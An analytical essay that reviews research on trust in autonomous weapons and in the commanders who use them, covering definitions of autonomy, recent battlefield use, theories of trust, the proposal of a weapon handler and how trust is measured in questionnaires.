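# Trust in autonomous weapons and trust in the commanders who use them

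## Autonomous weapons, their commanders and the people asked to trust them

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone, which arguably fits this definition, has been able to search for and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Small computers and image-recognition software have since given similar abilities to much cheaper machines, which both sides in the war in Ukraine are now trying out.

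A government buys and deploys an autonomous weapon, an officer authorises its use, and an operator launches it. Soldiers who fight beside the weapon, and citizens whose government uses it, can have different opinions of the weapon and of the people responsible for it. Researchers study both opinions as forms of trust, meaning roughly a willingness to depend on someone or something.

### Types of weapon, and software that only advises

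Much of the debate uses terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive on such weapons in the American forces. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, but it may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer through the final approach by itself. A missile that homes in on the one aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance.

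The department allows an operator to select either a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify as a specific group, so a drone with orders to attack any tank it meets is autonomous. A drone that an operator sends against one known formation is semi-autonomous, even if it chooses which tanks in the formation to attack.

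Other writers draw the lines elsewhere or don't draw them. In the British policy review *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, Krause (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the command relationship between human and machine, the kind of decision the human hands over, and how mature and reliable the machine is.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions for a human to accept or reject, and is not itself a weapon. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the examples of Gospel and Lavender, which Israel's forces have used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations. A human can misuse such advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the human could have checked it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or when the same advice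 from a human would have been accepted. Kahn and colleagues class the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 as algorithm aversion. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot the airliner down in 1988 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### One attack, with the human in three positions

Military writers often describe a human's role in an attack in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief defines the usual terms. A human is in the loop when the weapon can apply force only with human authorisation. A human is on the loop when the weapon needs no authorisation but someone supervises it and can override it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon attacks without authorisation or supervision.

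Just Security's 2026 commentary *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example that can illustrate all three. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it.

Suppose first that the operator is in the loop. The drones reach the area, their software picks out shapes that resemble tanks, and they send pictures back to the operator. The operator decides that one shape is an enemy tank and marks it, and a drone attacks it. If the operator is unsure, or loses the radio link before marking anything, the drones do not attack.

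When the operator is on the loop, the same drones find the same tanks and start their attack runs without waiting for approval. The operator watches and can call a drone off, for instance because the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank. Because the attack now goes ahead if the operator does nothing, the value of the supervision depends on how many seconds the operator has to act and whether the link to the drone holds. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and counts it as one kind of autonomous weapon.

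With no operator in the loop, people make all their decisions before the drones find anything. Someone enters a search area, a time limit and a description of the target, and launches the drones. After that, nobody sees if the drones have mistaken a tractor for a target, or if a crew is climbing out to surrender.

Just Security considers a harder version of this case, in which the formation has broken up and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. The brigade selected a particular formation that no longer exists, and a lone tank under the trees may never have belonged to it. If the drones attack whatever tanks they find, the attack has arguably changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous, even though the drones themselves are the same.

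The same drone can therefore fall into either category, depending on how the force using it chooses to operate it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission by itself with an operator "on the loop", supervising it. But its chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack once the Altius has identified a possible target. Anyone deciding whether to trust an Altius has to know, or guess, how the force that has it chooses to use it.

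### Who decides what

Political leaders decide whether to fight and for what ends, and they set limits on force that bind everyone below them. They and their appointees also decide which weapons the forces may have. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships from attack.

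The commander is the officer who authorises the use of a weapon and is responsible for it. The commander decides whether to use it in a particular place, at a particular time and against a particular enemy, and sets how large an area it may cover and for how long. Commanders range from a captain with a few drones to the head of a regional command with thousands of aircraft. In studies of trust in "the commander", the term can therefore refer to someone the respondent sees every day or someone they will never meet.

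The operator serves under the commander and runs or supervises the weapon during use. An operator in the loop picks or confirms each target, while an operator on the loop has mainly the power to stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon determines how to reach the target and when to strike. An autonomous weapon also determines which object to strike, within the limits its users set. Software developers, who are outside the chain of command, also influence that choice because they select the examples used to train the weapon to recognize a tank.

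Taking the operator out of the loop removes the operator's decision about the particular target but leaves the commander's decision in place. The commander may then be the last person to exercise judgment before someone dies, and must do so earlier and with less information, because the target may not yet be in view. In theory, the more autonomous the weapon, the more the quality of the commander matters.

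### Use in 2026

Most of the Ukrainian drones that strike after losing contact with their operators are semi-autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, dates both sides' growing interest in machine vision to at least mid-2023. Machine vision here means software that stores an image of a target and keeps the drone locked onto it, even if the target moves. Ukraine wanted it because Russian jamming kept cutting the signal before drones reached their targets.

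Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained how drones with tracking software reach their targets in a Business Insider interview, on which El HuffPost based *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator recognises a target on the screen and marks it. The software then tracks it, and if jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone keeps flying to that target. Zhluktenko said that humans still have a significant role in all the systems now in the field, above all in choosing the target.

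That may be true of how crews use them, but descriptions of the hardware differ. The figure in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) comes from a defence source and covers about three months to early September. Rozouvan writes that the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. El HuffPost lists it among drones that keep following a target after a human has marked it. These reports do not show how many of the 10,000 flew with a target already marked.

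Weapons that select targets without human approval are rarer. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a human approving each intercept, because a mass attack leaves no time for approvals. Its targets carry no crew, but Ukrainian experts concluded that a fully autonomous drone killed three civilians at a gas station in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drones in the attack had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent out no radio signals. Investigators also found a small commercial computer that held images of the terrain and code specifying what kinds of object the drone should attack.

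The account comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators directed the drone to that gas station and that its software, which had learned to recognise propane tanks, selected the final target. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks. If the account is right, people have reason to distrust the drone because it performed badly, and a separate reason to distrust whoever ordered it sent to a place where civilians buy fuel.

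In the American and Israeli war against Iran, the best-documented use of AI has been in decision support. The Maven Smart System is American software that combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. Drawing on press reports, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command has used it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Before that war, an American corps using Maven with twenty people had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

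Speed on that scale puts pressure on the human who has to accept or reject the advice. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software, which also leaves the decision to people, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute. Many analysts share the work, but the figure helps explain the piece's concern about tired staff approving recommendations they cannot really examine.

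The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in June 2026, shows that planners are preparing for looser human control. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the American military foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

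### Who trusts, and what they trust

Researchers study trust among people with very different degrees of control over the weapon. Operators control it directly, and their trust shows in how they use it. An operator who trusts a drone too much will not call it off in time, and one who trusts it too little will abort good attacks. Troops nearby can neither monitor nor control the weapon, and they depend on it to tell them from the enemy. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 Ukrainian news report, warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

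Officers decide whether to use the weapon, and they have to trust both the operators who work for them and the superiors who issued the equipment. Researchers often survey cadets instead of officers because cadets are easier to reach. Citizens mostly know the weapon from the news. They run little risk from their own side's drones, but they pay for them and vote for the governments that send them. Krause treats these groups separately and found that trust within the armed forces was underdeveloped and little studied in 2021, while public opposition to lethal autonomous systems in Britain and the United States was considerable but fell when the question supplied context and avoided talk of life and death.

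These people may also trust different things, such as the weapon, the operator, the commander or the armed forces as an institution, and an answer about one is poor evidence about the others. An infantry soldier may trust a captain completely but dread the captain's new drones. A citizen may fear a government that uses drones precisely because they believe the drones are accurate.

Still, trust in an autonomous weapon is probably not independent of trust in the people behind it. Krause writes that trust in a system also depends on how far people trust its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. Krause bases this claim on another author's earlier work and offers no military data. The claim is plausible, though, because few soldiers and almost no citizens can test a weapon themselves, so they must often rely entirely on the people who vouch for it.

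If the remark holds for commanders, a soldier who trusts the captain should come to think better of the drone. The soldier might instead go along with the drone because the captain will answer for it, without thinking any better of the machine. Or the soldier might judge the captain's character and the drone's record independently.

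## What it means to trust a weapon and to trust a commander

A soldier may stay in position beneath a captain's drones because the drones have always worked, because the captain is a careful officer, or because leaving would mean a court martial. The soldier behaves the same way in each case, but the first is a reason to trust the drones, the second is a reason to trust the captain, and the third produces obedience without trust.

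Predictability-based trust is the expectation that a person or thing will perform reliably. Interpersonal trust is the willingness to depend on someone because of their values, intentions and character. People can have predictability-based trust in machines and in each other. For example, a soldier may trust a driver to arrive on time but not trust him with anything else. Writers disagree about whether anyone can have interpersonal trust in a machine.

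### What trust adds to prediction

Much research on trust uses a definition from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Troops near an autonomous weapon are vulnerable to its actions in this way.

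But Mayer and colleagues also require that the truster see the other party as acting by choice, which seems to exclude most weapons. And they say predictability is not enough for trust. If a superior always punishes whoever brings bad news, subordinates can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out Annette Baier's view that they differ because trust can be betrayed. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray them. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some writers therefore call trust in artifacts a category mistake. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, still speak of trust in an AI system, but they mean a set of expectations about its behaviour, with no assumption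 about its motives.

People seem to mean several things by "trust". *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words connected with trust and found four clusters: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. "Reliable" and "capable" make up performance trust, which people mostly apply to machines. When people judge each other, they also consider moral trust, which covers "sincere" and "ethical".

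Wood shows that these qualities can conflict within one weapon. A targeting system may find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of civilians standing next to them. Another may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold fire when civilians are near. There is no single answer to which is more trustworthy. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force may have no use for a lethal drone that a unit fighting a regular army values highly.

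### Reliance, confidence and support for a policy

Reliance is acting on what a system or person says or does, regardless of how one feels about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which deals with AI advice in general, treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as the behaviour of accepting or rejecting advice. It notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Devitt (2018) gives the example of people who keep using services even though they know that companies may share their data.

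Soldiers often have even less choice. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a coworker but seems to trust him, because he works with him. He does so only because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. Many superiors in an army have that kind of power. A platoon that advances behind an autonomous vehicle has shown that it obeys orders, but it may still think the vehicle is dangerous.

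Confidence has no settled meaning. Mayer and colleagues adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction, in which people are confident when they do not consider the alternatives, and trust when they choose to run a risk they recognise. On this view, a soldier who never thinks about the drone overhead is confident in it, and one who considers moving away but stays trusts it. Balis and O'Neill report that some writers say trust involves a judgment of moral integrity and confidence does not, while others reserve "confidence" for a judgment about a particular event. Someone who tells a pollster they are confident in a weapon could mean any of these.

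Support for a policy on autonomous weapons is a judgment about what a government should do, and it can differ from trust in the weapons. A citizen may think the weapons are unreliable and still want the army to have them because the enemy does. Another may believe the weapons hit the right target more often than soldiers do, but want a ban because they think a human should make any decision to kill. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) names three groups whose trust armed forces seek when they develop such weapons: their own personnel, the public and allied countries. Only the personnel are likely to work beside the weapons, so the trust that citizens or allies report may be mostly an opinion of a government.

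### Why soldiers trust a commander

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a specific domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the person they might trust.

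A captain with ability knows what the drones tend to mistake for a tank. A benevolent captain delays an attack because a patrol is still out. A captain with integrity follows the rules on civilians even when no superior is watching, and reports strikes that go wrong. Ability is specific to a domain, so soldiers may have good reason to follow an officer through a minefield but no good reason to accept the same officer's opinion of image-recognition software.

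Of the three qualities, only ability applies easily to a weapon. An engineer can make a drone avoid friendly troops, but the drone does not wish them well. If it follows a rule about civilians, that is because someone wrote the rule and nobody has removed it.

Research on combat leaders supports part of this account. Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton (2009), in *Trust and Influence in Combat*, tested a model of how leaders earn their subordinates' trust, once in combat and once outside it. Both sets of results fitted a modified version of the model. Leaders earned trust by being credible, which took both competence and good character, and by making cooperation worthwhile for everyone in the group. Organisational structures that encouraged leaders to cooperate with their subordinates also helped. The more subordinates trusted a leader, the more they accepted that leader's influence.

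Sweeney and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that checks whether a proposed set of causes fits the observed correlations. A good fit makes the model plausible but does not rule out others. For example, soldiers may accept a leader's influence first and come to trust the leader later because the orders turned out well. The studies also concern trust in leaders, not in weapons. But if their findings are right, a trusted commander who vouches for a drone should find it easier to get soldiers to work with it, whatever they privately think of it.

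### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers at present have no way to develop the trust that an autonomous weapon requires. Their slides for a talk on the subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call the two kinds of trust "thin" and "thick". Thin trust rests on knowing what something will do, and thick trust on knowing why. The argument has five steps:

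1. Soldiers need only predictability-based trust in ordinary equipment. A rifle has no reasons for what it does, so it is enough to know what it will do.
2. Soldiers need interpersonal trust in one another. Battle puts them in situations that their training did not include, where they have to understand why a comrade acts.
3. An autonomous weapon that adapts to changing conditions is not predictable enough for soldiers to trust it as equipment.
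4. Soldiers therefore need to trust it more as they trust a comrade, by understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
5. Armed forces buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy units in ways that prevent soldiers from gaining this understanding.

Roff and Danks call it a paradox that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less soldiers can trust it, at least in the near future. They mean that soldiers have less reason to trust it, though soldiers may feel quite differently. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Michael Mayer (2023) reports that people often expect a new machine to work perfectly, then trust it less than it deserves after its first errors. Calibrated trust, which matches the machine's actual performance, is hard to reach whether people start with too much trust or too little.

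**Is the weapon too unpredictable?** Roff and Danks have in mind a weapon that chooses its own targets, responds to shifts in context, and makes plans that extend beyond its immediate goal. In their slides, they describe such weapons as probably in the near future. The radar-hunting Harpy is much simpler. Soldiers who know which radars are switched on have a fair idea of what it will attack, so the argument is no reason for them to treat it as anything but equipment.

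Even with a more advanced weapon, some surprises matter much more than others. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Soldiers outside probably don't need to know its path, but they do need to know whether it will shoot a man with his hands up. If tests can settle that, the robot may be predictable enough to trust, even if nobody can predict its path.

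The argument also faces a legal difficulty. Wood points out that humanitarian law requires users to be able to control their weapons' effects and prohibits armies from using fundamentally unpredictable weapons. An autonomous weapon that is too unpredictable to trust as equipment may therefore also be too unpredictable to be legal, in which case soldiers should never have to decide whether to trust it.

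I don't think this disposes of the problem, because a weapon can pass every test and then meet conditions that nobody tested.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, concludes that nobody can fully assure an autonomous weapon's reliability, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and operations bring unexpected situations. Danks writes in *Increment* that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building systems that recognise when the context has changed.

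In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure, when it varies with where a weapon is used and who uses it. A drone may deserve trust over open steppe but not in a town, or with a crew that knows its faults but not with one that received it yesterday. Roff and Danks's claim about unpredictability is most convincing when soldiers take a weapon somewhere new.

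**Must soldiers trust a weapon as they trust a comrade?** The obvious objection is that a weapon has no good will to depend on. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who would not trust an automaton even if its makers had programmed it to serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Roff and Danks concede in their slides that autonomous weapons lack human beliefs, desires and reasons. If soldiers need interpersonal trust but cannot have that kind of trust in a machine, better training will not help.

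Roff and Danks can reply that soldiers need something less than good will. In Increment, Danks says that people can hardly know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation unless they understand what it prioritises. For example, learning that a drone's software gives more weight to hitting a target quickly than to checking it twice would help an operator guess what the drone will do in a place it has never been. But the operator would still only be predicting the drone's behaviour. Thick trust seems to combine an understanding of why someone acts with a belief that they mean well, and only the understanding is possible with a machine.

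A commander can make an unpredictable weapon more predictable by giving it a smaller area, a shorter time and a narrower description of the target, or can leave it behind, so soldiers don't necessarily have to trust it more deeply than a predictable one. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers tend to talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers talk about whether humans can control it. Soldiers need less trust in a weapon when human control over it is good enough.

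The comparison with comrades also slightly overstates how well soldiers understand the people they trust. Infantry depend on artillery crews and pilots they have never met and whose reasons they can only guess. They assume that these strangers know their jobs and follow the rules. Wood adds that people trust each other even though nobody can see into another person's mind. So soldiers may need less insight into a weapon than Roff and Danks require, though with human strangers they can at least assume a shared wish to stay alive and not to kill their own side.

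Roff and Danks's argument about the obstacles posed by procurement and training is now dated. A British military-ethics training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, links their concerns to rules that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Those rules require people who work with military AI to have suitable qualifications and experience, designers to make systems easier to understand, and the ministry to keep assessing each system throughout its life.

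Rules of this kind address the obstacle directly, but they do not show how well a corporal understands a particular drone. They also mainly cover the people who work with a system, and a nearby platoon may never see the training material.

Other researchers think that soldiers can learn enough. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues recommend showing users a system's goals, its limits and its assessment of the situation, then training them with it in realistic scenarios. Michael Mayer describes an American study of a squad with a "packbot", a small ground robot. Displays of the robot's intent and logic improved conditions for trust, such as the soldiers' understanding of the situation. Trusting a packbot that carries equipment is much easier than trusting a weapon that might shoot the squad. Still, the study suggests that step five describes a past practice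 that armies could change.

Roff and Danks think so too. In their slides, they propose that whole units train with the weapon, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They also propose that armed forces change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone understands them, and that a specialist soldier act as the weapon's handler. They suggest that armies may need all three.

### The handler

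Wood bases the idea of a handler on how armies work with combat dogs. A handler cannot explain what goes on in the dog's brain, but has spent enough time with the dog to sense when it is about to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animals. Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI systems need the same familiarity, and that this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision.

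The handler would therefore join the machine while engineers are still training it. The handler would learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes and how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order the handler to attack with the machine, but the handler would have to judge whether using it there was lawful, and halt the strike if it was too dangerous. After the mission, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. The handler would also bear responsibility for what the machine does. Wood offers this as an answer to the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly answer for a machine's mistakes.

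Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while an error in networked software can appear in many weapons at once. Dogs fail from fear or frenzy, and machines from bad data, programming errors or enemy jamming, so the warning signs differ. Soldiers' affection for machines is also a problem. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though armies buy robots partly to spare soldiers such risks.

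More basically, familiarity might only make people feel that they are good at prediction. Wood accepts that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well, and that handlers need some technical knowledge too. Unlike a dog, a drone can also behave differently overnight because of a software update, and the handler's instincts will then be based on how it used to behave. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial of it with autonomous weapons, so nobody can yet say how good a handler's instincts would be.

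### Machine, handler or pair

Wood writes about the handler's own trust and leaves the wider public's trust to later research. According to Michael Mayer, Roff and Danks suggest that a handler could also bring the rest of a unit to trust the machine. Each unit would have a "liaison officer" who works closely with the system and comes to understand it, and other soldiers could adjust their trust through this officer. Mayer calls this the transitive property of trust, since soldiers who trust the officer would also trust the machine the officer trusts. He adds that the approach has limits.

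Trust is usually trust to do something in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a relation between the person who trusts, the person they trust, and the task. A handler may trust a drone to find tanks, but the infantry in front of it want to know whether it will attack them. The infantry may be right to trust the handler, and the handler right to trust the drone, without anyone having a reason to think that the infantry are safe.

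It is unclear what the troops would be trusting. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes a similar relationship in civilian life, where people rely directly on a bridge or a machine and indirectly trust the engineers who "stand behind" it. Balis and O'Neill expect that, as AI matures, people will trust both the system and the human who provides it.

An army could find out whether troops trust the drone or the handler by changing one and keeping the other. If the troops are as relaxed as before when a familiar handler brings an unfamiliar model of drone, they trust the handler. If they are as relaxed when a stranger brings the usual drone, they trust the drone. If each change on its own makes them nervous, they trust the pair.

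According to Wood, it makes the most sense to trust the handler and the system as a pair. A handler is valuable because of long experience with one particular system, just as a trained dog may not obey someone who has merely bought it. Troops who assume that a good handler will be equally good with a new machine trust too much.

The handler can also make trust in the machine less necessary. If the troops believe the handler will stop the drone before it harms them, they are depending on the handler's skill and concern for them, which is ordinary interpersonal trust. This works only while the handler can intervene. Once a drone flies beyond radio contact, the troops depend again on the drone itself and on what the handler and the commander decided before launch.

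### Four cases from in front of the weapon

Imagine a squad in an armoured carrier, hidden in a tree line ahead of its own side's drones. The enemy uses the same model of carrier. A commander is about to launch a drone that will attack any carrier of that model inside a search area, and nobody can recall it after launch.

A reliable drone attacks carriers inside the area and nothing else. An unreliable drone strays outside the area on one flight in twenty and attacks whatever it finds there. A trustworthy commander finds out where the squad is and keeps the search area away from it, even if some of the enemy escape. An untrustworthy commander is equally skilled but would sacrifice the squad to destroy an enemy column.

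If the drone is reliable and the commander is trustworthy, the squad can stay where it is. The soldiers have good reason to trust both, and an observer can't tell from their calm which of the two they are counting on, which the soldiers may not know themselves.

**Reliable drone, untrustworthy commander.** The drone's reliability now adds to the danger. If the commander draws the search area over the tree line, the drone will attack the squad as dependably as it would attack the enemy, so the soldiers would have better odds against a drone that often missed. Because they can predict what the drone will do, they can escape by driving out of the search area if they learn where it ends. More testing of the drone would not make them safer. If it kills some of them, the commander has betrayed them, and the survivors have no complaint about the drone.

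**Unreliable drone, trustworthy commander.** A commander who has heard about the stray flights can keep the squad safe by pulling it back first, using artillery or leaving the drone in its crate. The soldiers then don't need to trust the drone, because they can trust the commander. But suppose the fault appears only over snow, and the manufacturer tested the drone in summer. The commander may then launch it in good faith, and benevolence and integrity won't protect the squad from a fault the commander doesn't know about. Soldiers can be right that the officer is careful and still be wrong to conclude that the drone is safe.

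When the drone is unreliable and the commander is untrustworthy, the soldiers have reason to distrust both, but they must still rely on both if they are ordered to hold the tree line. Even if they find out where the search area ends and leave it, the drone may follow them out.

The commander's character matters more to this squad than the drone's quality, because a commander who knows that a drone is bad can decide not to use it, but a good drone cannot make up for a commander who does not care about the squad. Character loses this advantage if a superior orders the launch, or if the drone is the only way to stop an attack that would otherwise kill the squad.

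Engineers could also protect the squad from its commander, for instance by making the drone avoid any carrier with a friendly identification signal. The soldiers would then depend on the engineers and on whoever has the authority to switch that feature off. Wood's handler is another safeguard, because a handler who notices that the search area covers the tree line should refuse to launch. But the squad would have to trust a subordinate to defy the commander.

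## How trust in the weapon and in the commander is measured

A squad may trust the drone, the commander or both, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues write in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (2022) that researchers have mostly used surveys to measure trust in teams of people and machines. Researchers can also watch what people do, or change what people know about a weapon or a commander and see whether their trust changes.

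### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in machines is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I can trust the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

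One unfavourable statement is that the system's action "will have a harmful or injurious outcome", which is true of any weapon that works. A soldier who expects a drone to kill the enemy as intended could rate this statement 7, which reverse scoring turns into a 1. If the soldier's other answers all counted as 6, this one would lower the drone's average to about 5.6.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on Americans who read short descriptions of civilian AI systems. One was a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. Trust averaged 3.4 among people who read that the assistant had once recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and 5.0 among those who read that its recommendation had worked well. In a second study, the assistant either ranked plans by quality or put companies that had paid for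 placement at the top of its list. Trust averaged 5.1 for the first version and 2.8 for the second.

The score therefore depends on both competence and integrity, so a low score does not show which of them people doubt. The dishonesty in the second study was also arguably the company's, so a low rating of a machine may include a judgment of the people behind it. Soldiers' ratings of a drone could likewise include their dislike of the commander it belongs to.

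McGrath and colleagues also made a short version for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly. Its three statements are that the user is confident in the system, that it is reliable and that the user can trust it. Soldiers could answer these between missions, but none mentions integrity.

Other questionnaires measure the parts of trust separately. Malle and Ullman turned their four clusters of trust words into sixteen items, including "consistent" for reliable, "skilled" for capable, "candid" for sincere and "principled" for ethical. Each cluster gets its own score, so a weapon can score high on performance and low on morality. They have since revised the questionnaire. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots, notes that they reported no test of the earlier version's validity.

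In Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "dependable", "responsible" or "friendly". According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), Schaefer's paper on the scale does not define trust.

Yamani, Long and colleagues found that two widely used scales of trust in automation measure two different things (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, 2024). If one study finds high trust in a drone and another finds low trust, the difference may therefore come from the questionnaires rather than from the soldiers' views.

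Questionnaires about trust in people are older than those about trust in machines. Mayer and Davis wrote one in which employees rate a manager's ability, benevolence and integrity, and a researcher can replace the manager with a commander. Adams (2006) tested two military scales for Canada's defence research agency, including one about trust in teams.

### The US Army's questionnaire for armed drones and robots

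In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey argue that general questionnaires miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, where soldiers are under great stress and a mistake may kill. They add that researchers validated the existing scales mostly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. These are good reasons to write new questions, but they do not report a test in which a general scale did worse than their own.

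Experts from the military academy at West Point helped write the questionnaire. Soldiers compare AI with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they pair up with, in tasks where a failure could get someone killed. The tasks include staying hidden, not firing on their own side, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answer some questions on a scale from 1 to 5, mark others true or false, and explain their answers in a few words.

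The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Played two missions with no robots, then with the robots the Army expects to have in 2030 and in 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four kinds of drone, handled them and heard why some failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulation |
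| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them against other troops with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or fired an armed four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

In the force-on-force exercise, eleven members of one platoon answered surveys about trust before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions. Surveying soldiers repeatedly lets researchers see whether trust rises or falls as the soldiers gain experience.

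In something close to an experiment at the live-fire event, the laboratory put soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. Soldiers learned something real about the equipment, but the planned comparison ended early when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

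The questionnaire had problems. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the questions measure trust, each group should correspond to a recognisable part of trust. Three of the four groups made sense: whether the weapon follows the mission plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable questions about trust that ran in the wrong direction.

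Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blamed confusing questions and "double-barrelled" ones, which ask about two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but slow cannot properly answer whether it is "fast and accurate". The analysis also used only 67 soldiers across three events, which is few for this method. Mezzacappa's 2025 conference slides, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, list only the first two groups as factors of trust.

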